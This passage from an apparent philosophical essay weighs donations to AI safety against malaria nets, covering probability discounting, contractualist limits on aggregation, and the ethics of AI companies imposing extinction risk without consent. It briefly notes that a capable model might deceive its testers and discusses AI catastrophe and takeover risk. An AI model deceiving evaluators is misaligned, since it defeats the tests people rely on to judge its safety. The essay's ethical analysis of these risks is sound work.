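Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with only a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. People who discount tiny chances can avoid this result by asking whether everyone's efforts together have a reasonable chance of making a difference. But AI safety donors together do have a reasonable chance, so the argument against donating fails. People who insist on judging each effort separately are left with a rule that lets the asteroid hit. Kosonen concludes that discounting gives no reason to reject longtermism in either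 case.

This is a good argument against applying the threshold to single acts, and road safety is the basis for another. Under Buffon's threshold, a pedestrian could ignore the 8 in 1 million risk of crossing a road without looking. But someone who crossed that way once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of serious injury.

Monton and Smith, who also defends discounting small probabilities, respond by assessing a person's similar choices together over time. This justifies looking both ways before crossing a street, but most donors' chances are still too small to count. Someone who gives AI safety $10,000 every year for 40 years has a 1 in 25 million chance of being decisive, which is below the 1 in 1 million threshold.

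So the donor's case depends on counting other people's acts too, and Kosonen admits that this raises problems. It is unclear whose choices to include in the total. If only people alive now count, each generation may neglect a danger that several generations together could have removed. If everyone counts, including any intelligent aliens, what a donor ought to do depends on how many others face similar choices in distant galaxies. A utilitarian may also ask why the total matters, since nobody can choose what everyone else will do.

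According to one moral theory, groups have reasons to act and their members have reasons to do their part. On another, people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. On a third, a donor's choice is evidence of what similar donors will choose, so the donor should reason as if deciding for all of them.

Small chances of success add up across people only if they are at least partly independent. If a billion people pay Pascal's mugger, a reward is no more likely than if one person pays, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. Donations to AI safety add up better than this if each one removes a little of the danger. But if the main doubt is whether any research of this sort could make a superintelligence safe, the donors are closer to the mugger's victims, and adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above the chance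 that the approach works at all. A sceptic who puts that chance at 1 in 100 million, and who ignores chances below 1 in 1 million, can consistently ignore the whole field.

### What discounting costs

Rules that ignore improbable states can also rank options in a circle. In Kosonen's example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and the threshold is 2%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. A donor has three options:

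- Malaria nets save two lives.
- Pure AI safety work cuts the risk to 3%.
- Mixed work cuts the risk to 4% and saves one life.

Pure work is better than nets because it changes the risk by two points, which is enough to count. Nets are better than mixed work because a one-point difference doesn't count and nets save two lives instead of one. But mixed work is better than pure work because they also differ by only one point and mixed work saves a life. So whatever the donor chooses, another option is better.

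Even rules that avoid such circles can lead a donor to lose money for nothing. Suppose a donor with a threshold of 1 in 1 million prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people to saving two people for certain, but will get to use either option only if a 1 in 10,000 event happens. Beforehand, the big rescue has a 1 in 10 million chance, which is below the threshold, so the donor will pay a small fee to exchange it for the rescue of two. If the event happens, the big rescue has a 1 in 1,000 chance again, and the donor will pay a second fee to switch back. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen finds that probability discounting, including tail discounting, is open to money pumps of this general kind, and can't see how its defenders could escape them.

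A sharp threshold also has strange effects near the cutoff. If a threshold of 1 in 1 million applies to each donation, giving $9,999,999 to AI safety is worth nothing in the reference case, while giving $10 million is worth 100 million expected lives.

People who ignore small chances of doing good must also ignore small chances of doing harm. An engineer whose carelessness adds 1 in 1 billion to the risk of extinction could then disregard that added risk, even though thousands of such engineers would together add a risk that nobody should accept.

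### What refusing to discount costs

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternative is hard to accept too. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

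There are only three ways to respond. The first is to adopt a "reckless" theory, on which it is always better to take a slightly lower probability of a much larger prize. Such a theory is fanatical. The second is to adopt a "timid" theory, on which at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

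Timid theories have other problems besides the devil's bargain. Beckstead and Thomas prove that on any such theory, the best choice can depend on what happens in galaxies we cannot affect. Threshold rules don't even rule out all long shots. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain good.

Reckless theories conflict with principles that seem even harder to give up. One is that a gamble cannot be better than every result it could produce. The St Petersburg game offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory.

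They also show, under a few weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Such a person might therefore not rank AI safety first, because any project that offered a slightly better chance of an infinite reward, such as eternal life, would come before it.

### Small shifts in a large risk

Tarsney argues that extinction and survival are both quite likely whatever a donor to AI safety does, and that the donation moves a little probability from extinction to survival. The state table makes the donation look like a bet on a tiny probability because it describes the difference the donor makes. Tarsney thinks we should care about how things turn out instead, and when the choice is described that way, neither outcome is improbable.

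People who dislike fanaticism will probably dislike giving up certain benefits for small shifts as well. But Tarsney proves that a rule that always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift must rank some options in a circle. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be made a little better, and that a certain better outcome beats a certain worse one. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a shift of one third counts as small:

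| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one unit in every state but takes away four in one of them. The rule treats that loss as negligible, so it prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, even though D is certain to be worse than A. The cycle is much longer with a realistic threshold, such as one that counts only probability shifts below 1 in 1 billion as small, which takes about a billion steps. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less serious but doesn't remove it.

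Many theories that seem to guard against fanaticism don't do so here. When the chance of extinction is around 50%, tail discounting values a tiny reduction as highly as ordinary expected value does. An upper limit on value may not help either. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already likely to be near the limit, so saving one more life adds almost nothing, and a tiny cut in extinction risk can still be worth more. A rule that Tarsney calls quantile discounting always favours a sure improvement over a small enough shift in probability, but it ranks some options inconsistently, placing A above B, B above C and C above A.

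Tarsney recommends a middle position for people who find fanaticism hard to accept. They can decline to rank a sure benefit against a tiny shift in the risk of catastrophe, so that choosing either is permissible. They can keep choosing sure benefits for a very long time, as long as they stop before the whole series of choices leaves them worse off for certain. On this view, a donor may give the $10,000 to aid but can't say that someone who gives it to AI safety is making a mistake.

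### Which donations survive

If the threshold applies to the chance of being decisive, the answer depends on how much money or work we count together. All the figures except the workers' follow from the reference case.

| Who acts | Chance of being decisive | Thresholds it meets |
|---|---|---|
| A donor who gives $100 | 1 in 100 billion | Only Monton's |
| A donor who gives $10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion and lower |
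| A donor who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 10 billion and lower |
| An average AI safety worker | 1 in 3.7 million to 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 10 billion and lower, or at best Condorcet's |
| A foundation that gives $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million, exactly |
| A funder that gives $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | All of them, Buffon's exactly |
| All funders, if together they could remove the whole risk | 1 in 10 | All of them |

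If safety work is ten times less effective than assumed, every donor's and funder's chance except the last falls tenfold. The $10,000 donation then only just meets the 1 in 10 billion threshold, and the $1 billion programme falls short of Buffon's. A donation that meets a threshold must still be compared with aid, and at that lower effectiveness aid ranks higher if only present people count.

If an act counts only when its chance of averting a catastrophe is at least 1 in 1 million, a private donor should give to aid, while a large foundation with the same values may fund AI safety. A thousand donors of $10,000 each could also meet the threshold by pooling their money, although the pooled money would buy no more safety than their separate gifts.

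## Do the claims of individuals in need outrank a small reduction in everyone's risk?

A foundation large enough to meet the probability thresholds still justifies AI safety work by adding up tiny gains to billions of people. Some moral theories limit this kind of addition, which philosophers call aggregation. The best known is contractualism, which requires us to justify an act to each person it affects. A contractualist who moves $1 billion from malaria nets to AI safety must be able to justify the move to a parent whose child will die without a net. A larger total of lives saved is not enough, because no single person gains that total.

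### Why contractualists compare people one at a time

The standard version comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author explain it in *If contractualism, then AMF*, a post for Rethink Priorities whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones, a technician, touches exposed wires in a television transmitter room and can't get free. Turning off the power would end the painful shocks but interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should turn it off however many people are watching, because the most any viewer can complain about is ten lost minutes.

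In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), Emma Curran gives two reasons for comparing complaints individually. Nobody experiences the sum of many small harms, so nobody has a complaint as large as the sum. Weighing trivial complaints against someone's life also seems disrespectful to that person.

The number of people on each side can still matter. If we can save either one person or two others from death, Scanlon would save the two. If we saved the one, the second of the two could complain that we acted as if only one person were on their side. Many philosophers go further and accept partial aggregation, which allows us to add up smaller harms if they are serious enough to compare with the larger one. On this view, we may save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

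### Judging claims before or after the outcome

Bed nets and safety research both offer people only a chance of benefiting, so contractualists must decide how strong a claim to a chance is. Ex ante contractualists judge claims before anyone knows the outcome, by how much an act improves each particular person's prospects. Ex post contractualists judge them by what happens to whoever ends up worst off. Because donors must choose before the outcome is known, they weight each ex post complaint by how much their choice changes the probability of the harm.

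Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives a case where the strength of people's claims depends on whether we judge them by the risks beforehand or by the eventual outcome. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine. Exactly one of five other people will develop the disease, but nobody knows which, and one dose each would protect them all. If we judge by the risks beforehand, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a 1 in 5 chance of it. If we judge by the outcome, the claims are equal, because someone dies either way. On this second view, if there were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, the claim on their side would have 60% of the weight.

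Judging people's claims before the outcome is known and judging them afterwards both have awkward results. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die without a pill that causes nausea. Each of them would rather run a one-in-a-million risk than feel sick, so judging beforehand counts against giving everyone the pill, although doing so would certainly save a life. Judging afterwards can count against mass vaccination, because a vaccine that is in everyone's interest beforehand can still seriously harm a few people, who would then have a strong complaint. Rethink Priorities, which takes the vaccine example from the philosopher Johann Frick, prefers to judge claims beforehand.

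### Ten patients and a hundred million others

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

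Before the outcomes are known, treatment would remove almost all of a patient's risk of death, while research would lower each citizen's risk by 5 in 10 million. Each patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as each citizen's, so a theory that does not add up different people's claims requires Arthur to treat the ten.

Partial aggregation would favor the research only if the citizens' claims were serious enough to count against the patients'. Curran tests this with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's idea that a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if people may refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses to help, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong for him to stay where he is. So a tiny risk of death doesn't count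 against a near-certain death, and Arthur can't add up the citizens' claims against the patients'.

Judging afterwards would strengthen the case for the research if each citizen ran a separate risk, because about 50 more of them would die without it, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients'. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or nobody, so each of the 100 million has a complaint discounted by 99.99995%. Arthur can treat the patients and be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. Curran concludes that it would be wrong for him to choose the research.

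The last step is the easiest to dispute because it gives a shared risk less weight than separate risks with the same expected number of deaths. Many people think a whole country dying at once is, if anything, worse. Curran replies that expected numbers matter only as a guide to what will probably happen, because what will probably happen is the justification Arthur can offer the patients.

### The reference case as claims

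In the reference case, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers every living person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A malaria net lowers its user's risk by more. GiveWell estimates that delivering a net costs $6, so at $5,500 a life, saving one person takes about 917 nets. In an older example from Guinea, GiveWell estimated that people use about 79% of the nets they receive and that each net in use covers 1.8 people, so each delivered net protects about 1.4. On these figures, a net lowers each user's risk by about 1 in 1,300, nearly eight times the reduction from AI safety work.

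This average includes adults, who seldom die of malaria, so the gain for small children is much greater. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that, without nets, malaria would kill 0.88% of children under five each year in the parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the grant covers. A net cuts that risk by 24% to 56% for each year of effective protection, and nets there last roughly 18 to 24 months, according to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. Over its lifetime, a net therefore lowers a child's risk of death by 0.3 to 1 percentage points. As a rough check, GiveWell expects the grant to pay for 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise distribute and to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for about every 690 extra nets.

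| Way of judging claims | One person's claim to a net | One person's claim to AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, average net user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Beforehand, child under five in the Congo | 1 in 320 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Afterwards | A nearly certain death | A death discounted by 99.99% |

The last row differs so much because malaria deaths are largely independent of one another. Spending $1 billion on nets would almost certainly save close to 200,000 people, even though nobody can name them.

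A contractualist who rejects all aggregation should therefore fund nets, although AI safety work saves four times as many living people in expectation. The result is less clear with partial aggregation. Rethink Priorities describes a choice between helping Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and helping 200 people who each have a 1% chance. Helping the 200 also saves four times as many lives in expectation, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs and probably comes first. If 1,000 people each had a 49% chance of dying, we could add up their claims and help them instead. Individual claims to nets are eight times as strong as claims to AI safety work, a difference that falls between these two cases.

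Voorhoeve's idea doesn't clearly favour nets either. Few people would say that someone has a duty to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to spare a stranger a risk of 1 in 1,300. If that is right, claims to AI safety work can be weighed against the average net user's claim, and the larger total wins. The duty seems stronger when the stranger is a small child whose risk would fall by a full percentage point. So Curran's argument is more convincing when AI safety competes with near-certain rescue than when it competes with nets.

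The size of the grant also matters. A $10,000 gift for nets reaches fewer people than a larger one, but it still lowers each user's risk by about 1 in 1,300. The same gift to AI safety lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 1 billion. If the effect of safety work grows in proportion to spending, a funder would need to spend nearly $8 billion on it for each person's claim to be as strong as the average net user's, and $30 billion to $100 billion to match the Congolese child's.

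Rethink Priorities concedes that donors rarely know who will receive their nets, which spreads the claims across a larger pool of people. But in the reference case aid saves 200,000 lives, so the average person's claim is still based on more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved unless the pool contains at least 2 billion people, more than the population of Africa.

### Whom a duty of rescue covers

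Harry's obligation to cross the road is a duty of rescue, the duty to save someone in grave danger when doing so requires little sacrifice. The standard examples involve a particular victim whom the rescuer can see, but aid and AI safety work mostly help statistical victims, whose identities nobody knows in advance.

If we judge claims beforehand, any number of statistical victims can lose to one identified person. One commenter on *If contractualism, then AMF* calculated that if each net had a 0.3% chance of preventing a death, 330 million nets would almost certainly save at least 988,000 people. But no recipient's claim is stronger than a 0.3% chance of being saved, so a named patient facing certain death would come first. This is a serious objection to the argument for nets, because the reasoning that puts nets ahead of AI safety also puts expensive treatment for one patient ahead of nets.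 Judging claims afterwards avoids the problem for nets, because many people will certainly die without them, but it doesn't help AI safety work, because the risk of extinction is shared.

Rethink Priorities accepts that a special relationship or a past wrong can strengthen a claim, but doubts that either can outweigh much greater need. Suppose Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a repair, but he should save Carl. For the same reason, Rethink Priorities doubts that a donor in a rich country could justify helping homeless people nearby instead of far poorer people abroad.

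People not yet born have the weakest claims if we judge claims before the outcome is known. Any particular possible person is very unlikely to exist, because so much chance decides who is conceived, and Rethink Priorities argues that this reduces the person's claim almost to nothing. Curran assumes instead that future people have the same kinds of claims as we do and that the size of the population is fixed, but still finds their claims weak, because nothing we do now is likely to make much difference to any of them. On a strict contractualist view, the 100 trillion future lives therefore add nothing to the argument for AI safety in the reference case, because no future person's claim is stronger than a living person's.

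Curran thinks a contractualist who wants to help the far future should look for reliable ways to do so, such as leaving money in trust or paying for research and education that speed up progress. But these may not compete well with aid either, because bringing progress forward by five years might do a lot of good in total while improving each person's life only slightly.

### When living people face a large risk

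Rethink Priorities accepts that AI safety would beat nets if extinction were likely enough and the money reduced the risk by enough. The authors doubt that most people hold such views. Curran answers that a high risk is not enough by itself, because a claim depends on how much someone can reduce the risk. (Curran allows that people who face a grim future might have stronger claims because they are badly off, which is a separate moral view.)

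These positions are compatible. In the reference case, each living person has a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe, so everyone's claim to a programme that removed the whole risk would be at least ten times as strong as the Congolese child's claim to a net. A cut of one percentage point would be enough to match the child's claim. A government or a leading AI company might be able to make a cut that large, so these claims give them a reason to act. A donor whose $1 billion cuts the risk by a hundredth as much has a weaker reason.

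A worse harm than death could also strengthen a claim. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that someone whose chance of being tortured for 50 years and then killed would fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 has a stronger claim than someone whose chance of dying now would fall from 20% to 10%. Work against s-risks might then outrank malaria nets even for a contractualist. Rethink Priorities replies that such fates are very unlikely, since the AI would need both a specific kind of malice and enormous power. It also doubts that a contractualist would let a severe enough harm make up for any probability, however low. Contractualists aim to justify their choices to other people, and a slightly lower chance of torture in the distant future seems a strained justification to offer a child with malaria.

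Some people object that if AI did kill everyone, 8 billion people would have the strongest possible complaint against those who could have prevented it. One way to give these complaints more weight is to compare the harms first and discount for probability afterwards. Death by AI is as serious as death from malaria, so we could add up the 8 billion complaints and then multiply by 1 in 10,000. That restores AI safety's fourfold lead over aid.

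Curran rejects this order because of a case about a flight path. A new route would save many passengers time but add a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the only resident of a remote island. If we compare the harms first, convenience can never count against death, so we could not allow the route however small the risk. The objection is good, but a rule limited to comparable harms would avoid it and would still apply here, since bed nets and AI safety work both prevent deaths.

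The strength of a victim's complaint against a donor also depends on how likely the donation was to save them. Cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% averts one in a thousand of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, so a victim could complain only of being denied a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival. A child who dies of malaria without a net was denied a chance of between 24% and 56%. Victims of an AI catastrophe would have a different and probably stronger complaint against whoever built the AI, because imposing a risk on people may wrong them in a way that failing to reduce it does not.

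### Odd results when many people are at risk

The hardest cases for contractualists involve people alive today rather than the far future. In one that Curran discusses, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a nearby city, and an engineering project would make them safe. The money for the project could instead save Donald, who is dying in another city. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think a government should build it. But each resident faces only a 1 in 2,000 risk of death, while Donald faces almost certain death, so contractualism favours Donald whether we judge claims before or after the outcome.

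Curran's first reply is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects many places against many disasters can be almost sure of saving people eventually, and those people have full-strength complaints if it does nothing. Curran notes two weaknesses. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still lose to a certain rescue, which seems too strict. Officials could also justify useless projects by adding them to a good programme.

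The second reply depends on why the chance of helping is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and over a long enough period one probably will. Curran argues that with catastrophic risks, the main doubt is whether the work would help at all, and that waiting longer doesn't remove this doubt. This reasonably describes much AI safety work today, but the doubt is about the methods, and it would weaken if researchers found techniques they could show to work.

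On the strictest view, individual claims are compared one by one and never added together, so even fully reliable AI safety work would not take priority over saving one patient from certain death. If that work could eliminate a 10% chance that AI kills everyone alive, each person's claim would be worth a tenth of a death, which is weaker than the patient's. Partial aggregation avoids this result by adding up claims that are strong enough to count against the patient's. A 10% risk of death is strong enough, because a person could surely refuse to cross a road to save a stranger if crossing carried that risk. The claims of 8 billion people would therefore outweigh the patient's.

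Curran remains convinced that no number of late passengers could justify letting a train run over someone, and also that a plausible moral theory should at least permit work on catastrophic risks. Curran suggests that there may be no moral theory that can consistently support both convictions.

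## Does it matter that AI risk is imposed on people without their consent?

Companies are creating the risk from AI, and nearly all the people who might die from it never agreed to it. Many people think this makes AI risk a different kind of problem from malaria. The comparisons so far have mostly left this out and treated AI risk like the risk from an asteroid, a danger that nobody created and that donors can pay to reduce.

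Deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, can explain why this matters. They include constraints, which are rules against harming people or putting them in serious danger, even when doing so would do somewhat more good. A doctor may leave one patient to die to treat five others, but may not kill a healthy person whose organs would save five people. On these theories, harming someone is worse than failing to help them, so it needs a much stronger justification.

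### Why the rule needs limits

Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept both a right not to be harmed and a right not to have others put us at risk of harm. Taken literally, the second right would forbid almost everything, since even making toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills the neighbours. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right would drastically restrict freedom, but that a theory based on rights can't dismiss risks to others as unimportant.

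The simplest limit is a threshold, so that the right covers only risks above a certain probability. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to set the threshold, and that the threshold should take benefits into account. For example, an ambulance driver may take risks that a joyrider may not. Smith distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy, which is roughly how unusual things would have to be for the harm to happen. A toaster kills the neighbours only through an odd chain of events, but a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control might cause a disaster without one.

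A second answer is that people can exchange risks fairly. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, argues that a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson shows how a society can gain by accepting many risks that would each look too dangerous on their own. Suppose a policy has an even chance of losing one unit of well-being or gaining two. A planner who uses Buchak's risk weighting, with r(p) = p², values it at −0.25 and rejects it. But three such policies together are worth about 0.09, so the planner accepts them. With a hundred, the chance of an overall loss is 0.04%. The argument requires the risks to be largely independent, and it assumes that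 society will stop policies that turn out badly and that none of them could cause a catastrophe. It also adds up well-being across people, so it doesn't guarantee that each person gains.

Consent and compensation can also justify a risk. A patient who agrees to an operation cannot fairly complain about its known dangers, and a factory can pay its neighbours to accept a small chance of an accident.

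### The risk that developers impose

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and up to 20% from Elon Musk.

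Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment about the whole industry over ten years, not an estimate of the danger from releasing any one product. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, while AI companies have asked almost none of the 8 billion people they may be endangering. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thinks developers have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does, because many more lives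 are at stake and there are no reliable probabilities.

A threshold for acceptable risk does little to justify AI development if the risk is anywhere near 10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name their "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and set his own at 2%. He argues that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. He also thinks developers should have to prove before release that the risk is small, and that current tests can't prove this because they can't cover every situation and a capable model might deceive its testers.

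### Could the benefits justify it?

Advanced AI could benefit the same people it endangers, for instance by curing diseases, and Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation suggests that even a large risk could be worth taking for the average living person. But Hansson's condition must hold for each person. The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than healthy children do, so no timetable works to everyone's advantage.

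The gains are also unequal. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Developers would die in a catastrophe too, so they are not risking only other people's lives for profit. But people who have no stake in the companies and no say in what they do face the same danger.

AI also fails Stefánsson's conditions for accepting social risks. Successive models rely on similar methods, so a flaw in one may well appear in the next. Society may struggle to stop a harmful experiment once powerful groups profit from it. Stefánsson's example is Sweden, which opened its publicly funded schools to private companies in the 1990s. Most experts now seem to judge the change harmful, but lobbying has helped defeat attempts to limit the companies' dividends. Extinction would also end the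 series of gambles. A planner who looks only two gambles ahead might accept an even chance of extinction for a gain of two units, but one who expects a hundred favourable gambles would refuse. Stefánsson allows that a planner who expects humanity to die out anyway might be more willing to take the risk, which is close to Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk.

Paying people for the risk would be impossibly expensive. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the US Department of Transportation's figures, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $70,000 a person, or $24 trillion for about 340 million Americans. That is eight times the combined value the two companies were hoping for. Compensation for a 10% risk would cost ten times as much. These are probably underestimates, because the $7 million comes from what people will pay to avoid much smaller risks. People would also have to be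 paid in advance, because nobody could pay them after extinction.

### Can the public consent?

Giving every person a veto would block almost any large project, including much of the technology that made people richer. But Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

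There were no such elections when Häggström wrote in August 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the American midterms of November 2026 favoured candidates who back AI regulation. That result gives developers less of a mandate to press ahead. Even an American vote for rapid development would represent only about 4% of the world's people.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, supports a global ban on developing superintelligence until people know much better how to do it safely. But he had not signed a public statement that would also keep the ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in", partly because he was unsure what support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. That doubt is reasonable, since people rarely vote on inventions, but it is weaker while the technology might kill them. A majority vote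 also doesn't establish the minority's consent, so someone with a strict view of rights could still object to a 10% risk that most voters had approved.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people in AI companies hold utilitarian views that most of the public rejects, and that letting such a small group gamble with humanity's future is undemocratic. The democratic objection would be just as strong if the group's moral views were popular, because nobody authorized it to take that gamble.

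### Would someone else build it anyway?

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, says companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap, because a company that stops gives up the lead to the competitors least worried about the risks.

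If the risk of extinction would be 12% without a careful company in the race and 10% with it, everyone has a reason to welcome that company, even though it is helping to build something that might kill them. This is the best defence of working at an AI developer, but any company can claim to be the careful one, and its entry may make its rivals hurry.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* explains Carlsmith's decision to join the company. Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, but also that Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than Carlsmith would like. Someone who believes in moral constraints can accept all this and still object, because a constraint holds even when breaking it does some good on balance. Defending the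 decision against this objection requires showing that the constraint doesn't apply.

In *What Deontological Bars?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out when it is acceptable to join in a wrong that others will do anyway. The best rule he finds is to avoid acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm has broken down so far that those who keep it lose to those who don't. That explains why Ukraine may keep an army although universal disarmament would be better. It also permits people to support the least irresponsible AI company, since so many others already support AI companies. But Alexander notices that it would equally permit someone to become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. Most people would refuse that job, so the fact that others will do a wrong anyway can't always excuse joining in.

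*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the constraint applies only to people who themselves think their company is likely to cause great harm. On that view, it applies more strongly to Hubinger than to a colleague who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible. This seems right about blame but too lenient about duty, because people could avoid the constraint by not examining the risk. A drunk driver who feels sure of getting home safely still wrongs the pedestrians he endangers.

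### What follows for donors and voters

Even if developers are violating everyone's rights, that alone doesn't give a donor a duty to stop them. A moral constraint limits what people may do themselves, but doesn't require them to minimise the number of violations in the world. A doctor may not kill one person even to prevent two other doctors from each killing someone. Each of the three doctors has their own duty not to kill.

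| Duty | Who holds it | What it requires for AI | Does it compete with aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to impose serious risks | Developers, their staff and investors, and governments that build AI | Stop, slow down or show that the risk is small | No, because giving to charity doesn't make the risk acceptable |
| To stop others imposing them | Mainly governments, and voters through them | Regulate companies and agree limits with other countries | Only slightly, because rules cost little public money |
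| To help people in danger | Anyone with money or time to spare, including governments | Fund whatever protects people best | Yes |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international obligation to regulate AI on the right to life, which human rights treaties require states to protect. Stopping a company from endangering the public is similar to enforcing the law against drunk driving, which officials do without first asking whether the police budget would save more lives if spent on malaria nets. Voters can therefore demand strict regulation of AI without deciding whether AI risk matters more than global poverty.

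A donor with no ties to AI companies has only the duty to help, which is wider than the duty of rescue, and for that donor AI safety and aid compete. If one person has fallen into a river and a murderer has pushed in another, a passer-by who can save only one has little or no extra reason to choose the murderer's victim. Some people would give that victim more weight because the death would also be an injustice. But if AI safety work is a tenth as effective as the reference case assumes, a wrongfully caused death would have to count 2.5 times as much as a death from malaria for the work to match aid, which is a lot of extra weight for a difference the victims themselves might hardly care about.

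Donors who made their money by working on AI, such as the Anthropic employees who plan to donate much of their shares, may owe something to the people their work endangers. But Rethink Priorities' example of Bill's broken window suggests that such a debt doesn't outrank someone else's much greater need. An employee could therefore donate to malaria nets, but that wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to keep building AI.

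### Can preventing extinction impose risks too?

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, applies the ethics of risk to donors. Knutsson argues that imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is extreme, when the people at risk have not consented, and when someone else gets the benefit. It is especially bad when the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, a driver may speed slightly to get an injured person to hospital before the injury causes lifelong pain, but may not endanger pedestrians in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

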